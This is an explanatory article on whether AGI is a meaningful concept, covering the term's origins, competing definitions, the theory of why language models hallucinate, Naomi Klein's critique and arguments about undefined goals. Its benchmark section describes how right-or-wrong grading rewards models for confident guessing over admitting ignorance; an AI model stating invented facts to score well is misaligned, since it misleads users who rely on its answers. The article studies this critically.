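# Is AGI a hallucination of its proponents? The case against the concept and the replies to it

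## How the term AGI arose and what people mean by it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine whose abilities roughly match a human's in breadth and level. More exact definitions are disputed. The phrase dates from the late 1990s, and for about a decade it circulated mainly among a small group of researchers who felt that the rest of their field had given up on its original ambition. Today OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, both say they are working towards AGI. Critics say that the term has no settled meaning, that it helps companies raise money, or that the people who expect AGI are seeing something that isn't there.

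Most of the current argument is about large language models (LLMs), the kind of system that runs ChatGPT. Developers train an LLM on a very large amount of text to predict the next piece of text, then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They don't write the rules of chess or contract law into it, so any ability it has in either field comes from training. Developers often find out what an LLM can do only by testing it.

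Researchers who try to test for AGI mostly use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers, that researchers use to score and compare systems. A high score shows that a system did well on those tasks. Whenever someone offers such a score as a sign of AGI, the question arises of whether it shows anything broader.

The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe as programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as playing chess or diagnosing disease. A general system would cope with many kinds of problem, including some that its builders had not prepared it for. LLMs fit this distinction awkwardly, because they can handle a wide range of problems but the distinction does not specify how wide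 the range must be to count as general. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that in 2023 a group of researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's model GPT-4 because it could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law.

### An old aim and a paper about war

The goal of building machines with human-level intelligence is much older than the term AGI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2018 that this goal clearly inspired AI at its start and drew most researchers into the field for its first sixty years. Some of them expected to achieve it soon. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

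Pennachin and Goertzel describe the projects that followed. The General Problem Solver broke a goal, such as solving a puzzle, into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle them. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi, but it did not learn. Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in the 1980s, relied on trained staff to enter common-sense knowledge into a database in the notation of formal logic. The job proved enormous, and they judge that the project soon moved away from its original aim, producing a useful database and a specialised reasoning program. By the time they were writing, few AI researchers worked directly on the original problem, and its reputation was close to that of perpetual motion machines.

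They had a reason to tell the story this way, since they were building a general system and thought its chances were excellent. But Brooks agrees with them about what the field's founders wanted, even though he thought in 2018 that the field had nothing close to it.

The earliest reported use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud asked how new technology would affect the balance of power between states. His main worry was molecular manufacturing, meaning machines that build things, including copies of themselves, from the molecules up. Two rivals with such machines could multiply their arsenals in days. Whichever hesitated would fall behind, and each would have a reason to strike first.

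Gubrud saw AI as a second route to the same danger. He argued that reliance on people had limited weapons production during the Cold War, because people get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse. A general replacement for the human brain would remove that limit. He therefore used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems at least as complex and as fast as the brain, able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. He added that these systems did not have to work like a brain or be conscious, as long as they could take over from people in jobs that ranged from running a mine to planning a battle.

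*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes Gubrud's definition in its short history of the term but leaves out the words "industrial or military". The omission is small, but it makes the definition look more like cognitive science than it was. Gubrud was describing machines that could replace people, and he wrote the definition because that prospect alarmed him.

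### A title for a book

Gubrud's phrase seems to have gone unnoticed. The term in use today comes from a second coinage a few years later. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that "in 2002 or so" he and Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Goertzel recalled thinking that the term lacked a certain "pizazz" but was the best suggestion he had.

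Accounts differ slightly on when Legg suggested the term. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001 and add that he did not know of Gubrud's paper. Both years seem to be recollections, and the difference matters little. Goertzel dates his and Pennachin's book to 2005, which is too early. Springer's catalogue lists the hardcover as published on 30 November 2006, with a copyright date of 2007. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use of the term only afterwards. The two worked near each other in Maryland and first met at a 2009 conference on AGI.

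The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but Goertzel had two objections to that term. It implied that other AI was "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built very good chess programs, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" also usefully echoed the *g* factor, the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

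Although he spread the term, he also acknowledged its weaknesses. He wrote that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Both points have since become common arguments against AGI, but he did not consider them fatal. Some systems can still be more general than others, and he thought this was enough to give a research programme a direction.

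In the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel say they wanted software that could solve complex problems in many different domains and that ran itself, with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Gubrud only required a machine to do the job, without needing anything like a mind. The two origins of the term therefore point to different things, but this difference didn't come from a debate, because neither side knew the other existed.

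### DeepMind and OpenAI take up the term

Legg brought the phrase into industry when he founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. That August Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, describes him stalling in his first sentence before saying "AGI", as if he had only just realised what he was about to say in public. In 2009 Legg had predicted a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, according to a talk by the DeepMind researcher Oriol Vinyals that *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) summarises. Google later bought the company, and Google DeepMind now says that AI, "and ultimately artificial general intelligence", could drive one of the greatest transformations in history.

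OpenAI announced its founding as a nonprofit on December 11, 2015, with the goal of advancing "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, without needing to earn a financial return (OpenAI, 2015). The founders looked ahead to systems that would match people on "virtually every intellectual task", in a passage that the technology news site The Next Web quoted at the time.

The definition that people now quote most came a little over two years later, in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's web copy of the charter is undated, but The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported it as new on April 10, 2018. In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, takes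 safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise requires someone to judge whether a rival is close to AGI, so it depends heavily on the wording of the definition.

OpenAI has not kept to that wording. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI*, online in 2024, described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", a description that doesn't mention work or the economy. Sam Altman's *Our principles*, published in April 2026, still gives OpenAI's mission as making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but does not define AGI. The German news site heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), read the document as a turn from the future towards the present.

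### Three families of definition

There are now dozens of definitions of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as "a family of related concepts" rather than a single threshold, and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to people having different concepts in mind. Most definitions fall into three groups, according to what would determine whether a machine qualifies.

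One group takes human cognition as the standard. In his talk, Vinyals counted a machine as an AGI if it can handle the sorts of mental work that most people manage. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is more exact. It requires a system to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it takes its list of mental abilities from a theory that psychologists developed for testing people. Burnell and colleagues take a similar approach, but would compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A machine could easily pass one of these comparisons and fail the other.

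The OpenAI charter is the standard example of defining AGI by paid work, and Gubrud's definition is of the same kind. This approach avoids questions of psychology, since an employer can tell whether the accounts are in order without a theory of mind. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the charter doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. The charter's threshold is also an odd way to define "human-level", because no single person outperforms other people at most jobs.

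The last group of definitions concerns how a system learns. The AI researcher François Chollet defines AGI as a system that can efficiently pick up new skills and solve problems that its makers did not design or train it for. His is one of many definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). On this view, a long list of accomplishments proves little by itself, because a system might have achieved them all through massive practice. Tests should instead measure how much practice the system needs to learn something new.

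Two people could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they use different definitions from among these three. Suppose a company trains a system on one office job after another, with millions of worked examples for each, until it does all of them better than the staff. If those jobs make up most of the economy's valuable work, and the system runs without supervision, it is AGI under the charter's definition. Chollet would want to see it tested on a job that did not exist when its training ended. Burnell and colleagues would test it for separate abilities such as memory, attention and social understanding, and a serious weakness in any one of them would count against it, however well it did the office jobs.

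Doubts about the idea are older than the term. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum objected to talk of intelligence as a thing in itself. More recently, *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) criticizes the assumptions behind definitions of AGI, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues against making AGI the field's goal, and the writer Naomi Klein has used the word "hallucination" to criticize the people who make and promote AI. Goertzel, Legg and his colleagues at Google DeepMind, and the leadership of OpenAI defend AGI as a goal worth pursuing, and Hendrycks and his co-authors defend it as something one can define and measure. The division between critics and defenders is not strict, since one of those co-authors, Gary Marcus, has for years been among the best-known critics of the claims people make for LLMs.

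## Hallucination in language models and hallucination as a charge against people

Klein borrowed the word "hallucination" from AI research, where it means a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. In May 2025, for example, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for the birthday of their colleague Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example and gives a mathematical account of why such errors happen. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI, so they are explaining a fault in their employer's product.

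### How a model comes to state falsehoods

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. In the later stage, post-training, they try to make the model state fewer falsehoods, among other things.

False training text explains some false output, since the web contains many mistakes and conspiracy theories. But Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. This needs proof because some models never make errors, such as one that always answers "I don't know" or one that only recites true sentences from its training text. These models, however, fail at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of the language as a whole, including sentences missing from the training text.

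The proof compares producing statements with sorting them. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half of them random errors, and try to separate the two. Any base model can serve as the sorter. Look up the probability that it gives each statement, and label the statement valid if that probability is above a cut-off (one divided by the number of possible errors). The theorem then ties the two tasks together:

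error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the sorter) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

So if the sorter gets 10% of the pile wrong, the model will produce errors at least 20% of the time, minus two corrections. The first is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong. The second, δ, measures the model's miscalibration as the gap between the total probability it gives to the statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to shrink δ, because if scaling all those probabilities up or down together would improve the fit to the text, further training should do it. The argument doesn't depend on the model producing one word at a time, and the paper points out that human speakers do that too.

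The sorter's accuracy depends on the kind of statement. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise a misspelled word it has never seen, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short web article about the paper, illustrates the difference with pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs if people label enough pictures, but one trained to predict each pet's birthday from its picture will keep making mistakes, however advanced it is.

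For such patternless facts, Kalai and colleagues give a minimum error rate that depends on how many of the facts appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and a model can't work those out from the rest.

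The 20% is a rounded figure. The full theorem subtracts δ, a second term that depends on the number of wrong answers available, and a third that shrinks as the training data grow. With a million examples, the third term lowers the floor by nearly 12 percentage points. With a billion, the reduction is about half a point, and the floor for a perfectly calibrated model is roughly 19%.

Other errors come from a model's limitations rather than from missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Language models receive text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company, writes out intermediate steps. It spelled the word one letter at a time and counted one D. A better model can avoid this kind of mistake, but better reasoning can't supply the birthday of a stranger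 whom the training text never mentioned.

### Why guessing pays

A model could still say "I don't know", and post-training ought to teach it to. Kalai and colleagues think post-training often fails to do this because of how the field grades its models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly. Guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. A developer who wants a high score therefore does better with a model that guesses, even when the guess is likely to be wrong.

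If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess earns 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points on average, and the model should decline to answer. With that penalty a guess breaks even at a 75% chance of being right. More generally, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. The paper proposes that benchmarks write t into the instructions of each question. (It gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

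The paper reviews ten well-known benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. These include SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but the paper suggests that even there an admission of ignorance may score lower than a passable answer containing a made-up claim.

OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model ranks higher by right answers, although it made almost three times as many errors.

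This comparison shows that the usual scoring can favour the worse model, and its arithmetic is hard to dispute. It is weaker evidence that scoring keeps hallucinations going, because the two models differ in other ways and OpenAI grants that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Testing that claim would require training the same model twice, once for each kind of scoring, and comparing the results. The explanation is also convenient for a developer, since it puts much of the blame on benchmarks that the whole field shares.

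Contrary to a common claim, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for well-calibrated base models. A program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, but nobody would call it general. The paper also cites theoretical work by others showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A builder of AGI therefore can't avoid hallucination by relying on such a database. Hendrycks and his co-authors score hallucination as a weakness in their AGI test.

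### How often current models do it

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that gives one point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for a refusal to answer. In April 2026 the best net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 33 out of a possible 100, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the most right answers, 57%, but a net score of only 20, so it must have got about 37% wrong.

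The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. On the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the top score in the autumn of 2026 was 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Most models score lower on the new questions than on the old ones, so the rise from 33 can't be due to easier questions.

The page also lists a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that a model did not get right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, more than any other model, with a net score of 46. That implies about 22% wrong, and a hallucination rate of about 69%. A newspaper could make the model look fairly reliable by quoting the first of these two figures, or terrible by quoting the second. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, which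 means that it got fewer than half of the questions right and avoided errors by often not answering.

The next table scores four models in three ways. The SimpleQA percentages are OpenAI's. Those for AA-Omniscience are approximate because they are derived from the accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis published. The two tests use different questions, so only models on the same test can be compared.

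| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Neither | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 36% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

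On each test, the order reverses by the time the penalty for an error reaches a full point. A smaller penalty may not be enough, since Claude Fable 5.1 stays ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon until the penalty is a little over half a point. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong date in a pub quiz does less harm than a wrong dose in a hospital.

These figures come from hard questions that people chose to find the limits of what models know, so none is the rate at which models hallucinate in general. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, gives no overall rate either. Only five of the sources were empirical studies or evaluations of models, and the review did not pool results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

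The theory has a similar problem with definitions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, from which the 2025 paper grew, has no ordinary notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if it appears in the documents that the training text comes from. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The 2025 paper instead separates valid statements from errors, which is closer to what users care about.

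### The quarrel over the word

The term "hallucination" quickly became famous, and *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* notes that Cambridge Dictionary picked it as word of the year. But many people who study these errors in language models dislike the name. A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, while a chatbot that gives a wrong birthday has perceived nothing. Even Kalai and colleagues, who use the word in their title, say that the error differs fundamentally from the human experience.

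Some prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive, often to fill a gap. The term fits the birthday example better, since the model fills a gap with something plausible, but it still compares the software to a patient whose mind normally works.

*ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 paper by the University of Glasgow philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater, rejects both "hallucinating" and "lying" as words for ChatGPT's false statements. They use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech that is indifferent to the truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. They argue that ChatGPT cannot be concerned with truth at all, and that its makers designed it to produce text that merely looks truthful. They think the choice of word matters because metaphors shape how policymakers and the public understand a new technology.

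Bullshit need not be false, so on this view ChatGPT's correct answers are bullshit too, and a fall in the error rate from 75% to 26% would not change that. The term captures something real about base models, which produce true and false birthdays by the same process, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to trust the next answer.

Frankfurt's account also causes Hicks and colleagues some trouble. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a passage in which Frankfurt says that the bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts but necessarily tries to deceive us about what he is up to. It's hard to see how a program could try to do that if it has no aims. Hicks and colleagues can rest their case on indifference to truth alone, but there is some evidence against even that. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity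 carries information about whether its answer is likely to be correct. If so, part of the problem is that training does too little to make the model use that information.

### Klein's reversal

Klein (2023) comes to this argument from politics. In her Guardian essay of 8 May 2023, *AI Machines Aren’t ‘Hallucinating’. But Their Makers Are*, she asks why the industry doesn't call the errors "algorithmic junk" or "glitches". She answers that "hallucination", a word from psychology and mysticism, flatters the product by suggesting a mind that has briefly gone astray. A company can therefore admit a fault in a way that feeds the belief that it is creating what she calls "an animate intelligence".

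She is right about the connotation, since the word can flatter a product whoever chose it, but her claim about the motive is weaker. Kalai and colleagues trace ways of classifying hallucinations to a 2020 paper on programs that summarise text, more than two years before ChatGPT, so researchers were already using the term when the companies began to use it in public. OpenAI also argued in its 2025 article that hallucinations are not a mysterious glitch, which would be an odd argument to make if it were using the mystery to sell its products.

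Klein then writes that the people who make and promote the technology are the ones hallucinating, by which she means "seeing, or at least claiming to see, evidence that is not there at all". She picks out four hallucinations.

One is that AI will solve the climate crisis. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had argued that AI's risks were worth taking because climate change and other big problems are hard and people need to be smarter. Klein answers that governments have had smart advice on climate for decades and ignore it because following it would wipe out trillions of dollars in fossil fuel assets. She expects AI to make the crisis worse through the energy its servers use, the advertising it will deliver, and the fake images and text that make people distrust everything they read.

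Klein replies similarly to the promise of wise government. Consultants had claimed that AI would help officials see patterns of need and design better programmes. Klein doubts that politicians underfund public hospitals for lack of data. She says they know who pays for their campaigns, and notes that the largest technology companies had spent a record $70 million on lobbying in Washington the year before.

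The third hallucination is that the technology giants can be trusted not to break the world. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said of his competitors that he thought "the better angels" would win out. Klein replies that Google bases its decisions on what is best for its parent company's shareholders. The last hallucination is that AI will free people from drudgery. Altman had imagined a future in which people work as a form of creative expression and do not need a job to eat. Klein finds this attractive but says it requires free housing and free healthcare, which chatbots do not provide. Under the present system, she expects people replaced by AI to lose their incomes.

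The essay never uses the term AGI. It disputes the promised benefits of generative AI, and most of its argument would still hold if AGI arrived. If climate policy fails because of money and power, a machine that outperforms every climate scientist won't fix it. Klein even assumes that the technology is quite capable. She fears for the incomes of teachers, programmers, translators and care workers, which makes little sense if the technology can't do a large part of their work. (She does call it "glitchy code", and an employer can replace people with something worse.) It would be a mistake to cite the essay as evidence that AGI is impossible, because it doesn't claim that.

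A defender of the industry could also object that Klein counters the optimists' predictions with her own. In 2023 nobody could observe whether AI would help or harm the climate on balance. Her forecast may be better, since it draws on how companies have behaved before, but that would show at most that the optimists are mistaken. To show that they hallucinate, Klein would have to show that they see evidence where there is none.

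The phrase "or at least claiming to see" covers both people who sincerely see what isn't there and people who may know it isn't there. Klein moves between the two. According to the subheading, technology executives "are kidding themselves". She later calls the promises cover stories for the unpaid use of other people's work, and says the companies must know that this is theft, or at least that a strong case can be made that it is. Near the end she recalls that Altman boasted in 2016 of his guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and of land he could fly to. She takes this as better evidence of what he believes than the "flowery hallucinations he is choosing to share in press interviews". But if he is choosing which ones to share, he isn't hallucinating. Her later remarks, published in 2026 by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, are about how the technology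 is sold. She calls governments "marks", the word for a swindler's victims, who buy faulty technology for fear of being left behind.

### Four claims inside one charge

Calling AGI a "hallucination" can mean at least four different things: that the concept is empty, that AGI is impossible, that its promoters are making a sales pitch, or that its believers are deluded. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some are hard to reconcile with others.

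A critic who says the concept is empty would need to show that no available definition settles whether a given system is AGI. A good test would be to give informed people a definition and a full record of what some system can do, and see whether they agree on whether it is AGI. Widespread disagreement under every definition would support the critic. The existence of many definitions would not be enough, because each might be clear.

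A claim that AGI is impossible needs a definition first, so a critic who has called the concept empty can't then call it impossible. They can say that AGI is impossible on some definitions and meaningless on the rest. The critic must then identify a barrier that would stop any machine, or at least any machine of the kind companies are building. The work on hallucination shows how much such a claim depends on its premises. The proof that language models must hallucinate covers only calibrated base models, and a simple program with a database can avoid hallucinating. Failures of present systems are even weaker evidence, since a later system may not share them. A single working example would refute the claim.

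The charge of selling is about conduct, so evidence for it would include internal documents that contradict public statements, or predictions that grow bolder when a company needs money. A financial motive alone proves little, because people can profit from predictions that turn out to be true. Even a company that exaggerated how close AGI is, and profited from the exaggeration, could still build AGI later.

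Delusion is the hardest to establish, because it requires both a sincere belief and a fault in how the person holds it. The best evidence would be a record of someone who made a clear prediction, saw it fail, and remained just as confident without any new reason. Being wrong isn't enough, since careful forecasters are often wrong. A believer could also be right about AGI by luck and still have been deluded about the evidence. The belief isn't always comforting, either. Klein herself cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment at 10%. She thinks the imagined benefits help people live with that risk. That may be so, but it is a stranger explanation than ordinary wishful thinking.

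The charges of selling and of delusion conflict when they concern the same statement by the same person. If Altman knows that a promise is baseless, he isn't deluded about it. Both charges can be true of an industry, in which some people sell and others believe, and perhaps of one person over time, since people do come to believe their own sales pitches.

### How far the two senses resemble each other

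Klein and the researchers who study model errors use "hallucination" for different problems, and neither side has worked out how the two compare. A comparison can be inferred from their accounts, but neither side has endorsed it.

The two errors differ most in when anyone can check them. Kalai knows his own birthday, so he could mark all three of DeepSeek's answers wrong at once. Artificial Analysis can publish a hallucination rate for models because their answers can be checked in this way. No one can do that with the promise that AI will end poverty, which has no date and no agreed measure. Some predictions about AGI are easier to check, but only partly. Legg's 50% chance of AGI by 2028 has a date, but checking it also requires agreement on what would count as AGI, and a single 50% forecast can't turn out clearly wrong either way. These problems prevent anyone from publishing a similar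 rate for chief executives.

The two cases also differ in whether belief matters. In Kalai and colleagues' mathematics, a false statement counts as an error whether or not the model believes anything, so they can leave open whether it has a mind. Klein's charge, taken literally, depends on what people believe. A confident statement in an interview isn't enough to establish it, because the speaker could be deluded, lying or merely repeating what colleagues say.

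Much the same incentives reward the error in models and in people, though. On a benchmark that ignores wrong answers, a model scores better by guessing than by saying "I don't know". A founder who tells investors that nobody knows whether AGI is ten years away or a hundred may similarly lose out to one who names a year. Kalai and colleagues can propose penalizing models for wrong answers because the examiner already knows the right ones. People's predictions about AGI can be checked only later, after the money has been raised and spent, and often nobody goes back to penalize the wrong ones. The same goes for critics. A columnist who confidently announces that AGI will never come has set no date for checking the claim, and will face no penalty unless someone builds AGI.

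## The argument that AGI has no agreed meaning

Forecasts of AGI are hard to check without agreement on what would count, and critics have turned this difficulty into an argument against the whole idea. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The definitions of AGI in use conflict, so a system can satisfy one and fail another.
2. The conflict matters in practice, because forecasts and plans change with the definition.
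3. Therefore nobody can check claims about AGI.

Definitions of AGI often conflict. OpenAI alone has used two, one about paid work and one about being smarter than humans. A machine that answered every question brilliantly but needed constant supervision might meet only the second.

The argument came up in April 2025, when Google DeepMind published a paper on making AGI safe. Google (2025) defined AGI in its announcement of the paper as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" and said it could arrive within the coming years. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told TechCrunch that the concept was too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the paper's approach could apply to more than one definition and its argument did not depend on a strict one.

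Google's answer works for the paper's safety measures but not for its forecast of when AI will match humans at most cognitive tasks, so Khlaaf's objection is much stronger against the forecast. A method for keeping a powerful system out of a bank's computers is useful whatever people call the system. The forecast, however, requires counting cognitive tasks, and it isn't obvious whether reading a balance sheet is one task or twenty.

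Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied information technology policy for four decades, calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance" in the subtitle of his 2025 paper *Artificial General Intelligence*. According to Georgia Tech's account, he set out to learn whether AI threatens humanity's existence and found that part of the problem was that no one could agree on a definition. He concluded that society shapes how far AI can go and that the right policy depends on the particular application.

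That policy advice could be sound even if AGI were perfectly defined, since medical software and self-driving cars would still need different rules. The university's account also describes AGI as an all-powerful, fully autonomous "superintelligence", which is far more than Google's definition requires. Good reasons to doubt that anyone will build an all-powerful machine may not apply to one that matches people at most mental work.

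The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because conflicting definitions make a claim uncheckable only if the speaker doesn't specify one. The prediction "AGI by 2030" becomes checkable if the speaker restates it as "by 2030 a company will sell software that passes the following tests". Critics can add the premise that people who talk about AGI usually don't say which definition they mean. This is often true, but it is a criticism of how people use the term, which they could fix by stating their definition.

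### Values behind the definitions

That fix may be harder than it sounds if people disagree about more than words. *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart, argues that definitions of AGI differ because people's values differ. Intelligence, they say, is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another example, since a doctor who calls a patient healthy describes the patient's body and also implies that its condition is good. Likewise, someone who designs a test of intelligence has to decide which kinds of behaviour are worth having.

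Blili-Hamelin and his colleagues find such decisions throughout the literature on AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which on their reading treats other work as less valuable. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar also proposed an economic test, in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee. By contrast, *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper that tries to give the field a common vocabulary, leaves out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin's team finds this puzzling, because checking whether a machine has made coffee is no harder than checking whether it has written a good summary.

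Other choices are less visible. Most tests compare a machine with a single person, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom also considers the combined intellect of all humanity. Most accounts treat intelligence as skill in achieving any goal, so a machine whose only goal was to fill the world with paperclips could be extremely intelligent. An account that included the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing would lead builders towards machines that might refuse an order. In 2023, two well-known AI researchers announced that LLMs had already achieved "the most important parts of AGI". They admitted that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, but did not explain why those abilities mattered less than translation or writing code.

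Some of these choices may be made only for convenience. A researcher can test written answers without thinking cooking is worthless. *Unsocial Intelligence* partly answers this objection by arguing that standards change what they measure. Once university rankings exist, people start to organise their work around whatever the rankings count. A popular definition of AGI could steer money and talent in the same way, whatever its author intended. This is a good reason to argue about definitions in public, as the paper recommends, but it doesn't show that every omission began as a value judgement.

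The paper is sometimes useful to people who think AGI is an empty idea, but it doesn't make that claim. It treats the variety of definitions as a natural feature of the subject, and warns that sceptics tend to imagine their target as more uniform than it is. A larger group that included Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li later argued in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the illusion of consensus is one of six traps that the goal creates for the field. A claim about AGI can still be checked when it depends on values. Whether AGI should need a body is a question of values, but once someone has decided that it does, anyone can check whether a robot has made a cup of coffee.

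### How uneven progress pulled the definitions apart

For a long time the disagreement did little harm. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explained why in a 2026 essay. If AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then a human, one machine would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and it would hardly have mattered which one a forecaster meant. But AI's abilities turned out to be jagged, meaning that a system can be very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. Years could therefore pass between AI meeting one definition and meeting another.

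Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was useful in the early 2000s, when the alternative was a program that recognised postcodes or filtered spam, because all of those ideas lay in the same direction from there. She thinks the best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Serious people announced in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away.

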